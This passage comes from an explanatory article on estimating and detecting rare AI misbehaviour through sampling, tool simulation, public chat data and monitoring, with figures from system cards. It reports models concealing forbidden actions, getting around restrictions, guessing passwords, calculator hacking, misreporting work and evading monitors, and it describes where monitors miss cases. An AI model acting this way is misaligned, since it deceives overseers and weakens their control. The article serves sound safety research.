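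The limit is higher for failures that nobody has thought of, because an auditor has to notice them among thousands of harmless oddities, whereas a grader can count a known behaviour even if it appears only once. Williams and colleagues audited roughly 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release, and assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new, which is good evidence against new kinds of misbehaviour above that rate if the assumption is right.

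At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure in one message out of 200,000 would happen 12,500 times a day. Simulating more conversations would detect rarer failures, but only in proportion to the computation used. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling, but a developer would first have to know which conversations are risky.

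### Tools and new kinds of use

A chatbot's reply depends mostly on the conversation, which a developer can store, but an agent's next step also depends on the outside world. Suppose an employee asked an old model to repair a program, and it opened one file and ran a test. The new model may open a different file, and the record doesn't show what that file contained. The developer could let the new model work on the live system, but it might delete data or leak secrets.

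Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code from the time of the conversation, examples of past tool results, and read-only access to some online services. They tested the approach on about 120,000 internal coding tasks. A judge saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with it, about what guessing would give.

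That result shows that typical simulated work looks real to one judge, the language model GPT-5.4. It is weaker evidence about rare conditions. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a simulation whose tools worked slightly too reliably could look realistic and still hide that misbehaviour.

Simulating the tools can't supply requests that people haven't made yet. When a model gains an ability, users give it new tasks that don't appear in last month's conversations. The forecasts stayed accurate over several versions of GPT-5, which people used in broadly similar ways, but Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same after a large change in what a model can do. The mix of requests also shifts while the model stays the same. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's time in use than between one model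 and the next, although OpenAI's updates to its instructions for the models may partly explain this.

OpenAI has since used the method on a newer agent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation is useful for comparing the two models, but by the rule of three, a failure that never appeared in it could still occur in up to about one in 18,000 tasks. A few days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

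### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Private conversations give a company an advantage over outside auditors. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested public conversations as a substitute. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed in 2023 and 2024 to make them public, and had recent OpenAI models write new final replies. They then compared the failure rates in these replies with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

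In the three launches Williams and colleagues studied, the average prediction error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Some errors were much larger in Sheahan and Carroll's wider set of models, where 95% of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11. WildChat messages also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, even though people wrote them two years before the model existed.

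Six behaviours connected with agents, such as claiming to have finished a task or misreporting what a tool returned, had errors about 37 times as large as the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short exchanges with a chatbot that had no tools, and about 3% consist only of a greeting. A sample of 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of including a failure only if that failure occurs at least once in about 33,000 replies.

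Sheahan and Carroll also compared models from four companies. They had GPT-5.4 look for anything misaligned in the models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and ranked the models by the share of replies it flagged. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, the automated auditing tool, which puts models in staged situations that could lead them to misbehave seriously, such as by deceiving people or escaping oversight. The WildChat ranking and the Petri scores put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

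This agreement between a sample of everyday chats and a stress test has two possible explanations. Models that behave well in ordinary conversation may also behave well in extreme situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend mainly on common faults, such as complying too readily or making things up, and only slightly on the rare ones it was built to find. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. If the second is, a good overall score on a stress test would be weak evidence about the worst cases.

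### What monitoring found in Claude Mythos Preview

A company can also look for rare failures in the records of a model's use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners in April 2026, describes failures that occurred when the company's employees used it. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. In one case, the model came across the exact answer to an estimation problem in a way the rules prohibited, then took care that the answer it submitted was not suspiciously accurate.

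Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means, not pursuing a goal of its own. Monitoring also found other rare behaviours. The table shows how likely a test of ordinary use would be to reveal each of them, if every test were one independent interaction:

| Behaviour | Share of monitored activity | Chance that 1,000 tests show it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
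|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction | under 0.01% | at most 9.5% | at least 30,000 |
| Forbidden action followed by concealment | under 0.001% | at most 1% | at least 300,000 |
| Clear dishonesty | under 0.0002% | at most 0.2% | at least 1.5 million |
| Putting confidential material on public pages | under 0.0002% | at most 0.2% | at least 1.5 million |

For concealment, the calculation is

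1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 = 0.995%.

Anthropic nevertheless observed a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds, because its employees used the model so much.

### What the check before internal use missed

Anthropic had held back the first version of the model for 24 hours to check it for problems before employees began using it as an agent. A team ran about a dozen groups of tests, including an automated behavioural audit, attempts to persuade the model to steal its own weights, and a replay of a week of real coding requests.

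The team found no sign of consistent harmful goals, and the model refused to steal the weights even under pressure. But in the tests it sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by reporting steps it had not carried out. It was also better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor. The team recommended going ahead.

The most worrying behaviours appeared only later, in monitored use. Anthropic gives several reasons why the check missed them. Many were so rare that finding them would have required many records. The automated auditor was poor at imitating the very long working sessions in which they occurred. Restricting the model to a small group of testers also exposed it to fewer kinds of situation, and the short deadline encouraged the team to concentrate on blatant failures.

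Rarity was only part of the problem, because more short conversations would not have reproduced a session that lasts for hours. There had also been warnings during training, when the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes, or one in 2,000. Anthropic saw this kind of cheating but did not know whether it would carry over to real work.

Monitoring also showed that the model most often tried to get around a restriction when it lacked access it needed for a task, or when a fault stopped it from continuing. Testers can set up such situations on purpose. If these situations made up 1% of ordinary work and accounted for every attempt, an overall rate of 0.01% would be a rate of 1% within them. Testers would then need about 300 tests, rather than 30,000, for a 95% chance of seeing an attempt. Anthropic has since added evaluations aimed at these behaviours.

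The researchers also examined the model's activations during the episodes of concealment. They found active features associated with hiding things, manipulation and avoiding suspicion, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. The activations therefore contained evidence of the failure, but the researchers had already found these episodes before they inspected the activations.

### Later Claude models

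The September 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, monitoring of internal use found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (single replies), sometimes by exaggerating what the user had authorised. In fewer than 0.001% of completions, it prepared to start other agents with fewer permission checks than it had. Some nearly harmless oddities were equally rare. In one, the model was counting alerts that no person had answered. It invented a user, claimed that this user had congratulated it, and reset the counter.

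Anthropic also reports a rate of under 0.01% for similar behaviour in Claude Opus 5 and calls this comparable to the rate for Mythos 5. These figures don't show whether newer models are improving, because rates of 0.009% and 0.0001% would both be under 0.01%, although the first is 90 times the second.

In one of thousands of trials run by an outside partner, Fable 5.1 read files outside the test environment. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing in the same evaluation. Nobody had looked for the earlier failure until the second case occurred. Anthropic rates the incident as minor because the model changed nothing outside the evaluation and did not hide what it did.

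While preparing the system card, Anthropic's staff also discussed behaviours "rare enough that no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well". The company regards this as a permanent limit of tests that only observe behaviour. That is probably right when testers don't know what provokes a behaviour, but the Mythos Preview incidents show that it can become much easier to study once they do.

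### Common faults that nobody had tested for

Some released models have faults that a handful of suitable tests would have revealed. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that a few practice tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and that the model could earn a reward by guessing one. Anthropic then wrote a test with login screens in other settings. Mythos 5.1 and every other Claude model in production tried to guess the login details in 100% of attempts.

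One test with a login screen would have revealed this. Anthropic had checked its practice tasks for ways to cheat, but the older models it used could not find some of them, and it had not rechecked old tasks after improving the procedure. It has since removed about half of its computer-use tasks until it can repair them.

Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was missed for a different reason. The grading had no category for it, and a grader that looks for harmful advice will pass a reply with a correct sum, however the model arrived at it. The model was released with this behaviour even though it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured in these launches. It turned up in random samples of users' conversations, so users didn't need to do anything unusual to provoke it.

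Larger samples help detect rare failures, but they would not have fixed either of these problems. The login screens required a new kind of test, and calculator hacking required a new grading rule. Both cases also suggest that a failure is not necessarily rare just because no evaluation found it.

### How far the monitoring figures can be trusted

A published rate includes only the cases that monitoring found, and monitors miss some. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a system in which other Claude models read records of internal use and flag some of them. Software then discards most of the flags as likely false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining records a week. The system covers most, but not all, work by internal agents. In a test, one of the monitors flagged 72% of artificial examples of misaligned reasoning. If it did equally well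 on real cases, the true rate would be about 1.4 times the measured one, but nobody knows how closely real cases resemble the artificial ones.

Some flags have to be discarded. One monitor flagged about 1% of internal traffic. A behaviour that occurs in 0.001% of that traffic could account for at most one flag in 1,000, so people could not read every flag to find it. Real cases can be discarded too. The monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a researcher through the system. Anthropic thinks the stage after flagging focused too heavily on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

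Monitors also rely heavily on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI now runs a monitor whenever outside users run GPT-6 Astra with tools, but Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. So if monitors flag a model less often, it may be behaving better, or its misbehaviour may have become harder to see.

The figures are also hard to compare because they count different things. OpenAI's forecasts are rates per ChatGPT reply. Anthropic uses completions, interactions, training episodes or transcripts, which are records of whole working sessions. If an agent produces 100 completions in a session, a failure in one completion out of 100,000 could affect as many as one session in 1,000. Anthropic puts concealment by Mythos Preview below 0.001% of interactions, and clear cases of it below one in a million coding transcripts. These figures are consistent because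 both are upper limits and they count different units, but a reader could get a different impression of the risk depending on which one they saw.

The rate of concealment may also depend on how the model is used. Most of Anthropic's figures come from its own employees, who write a great deal of code and give the model unusual access, and for Fable 5.1 the monitored traffic also includes evaluations. Concealment could be much less common in everyday uses, such as asking for recipes. As Anthropic points out, it could also be more common where the model has a stronger incentive to conceal something.

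Finally, companies decide what to publish. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the Fable 5.1 assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but noted that it left out two related observations and some known gaps in the tests. Anthropic broadly agreed and said it needed permission from others to describe the two observations, which it considers less serious than the incident it reported. A company that monitors more closely will find more failures, and publishing them can make it look worse than its competitors. A short list of incidents may therefore reflect either a model that seldom fails or little monitoring.
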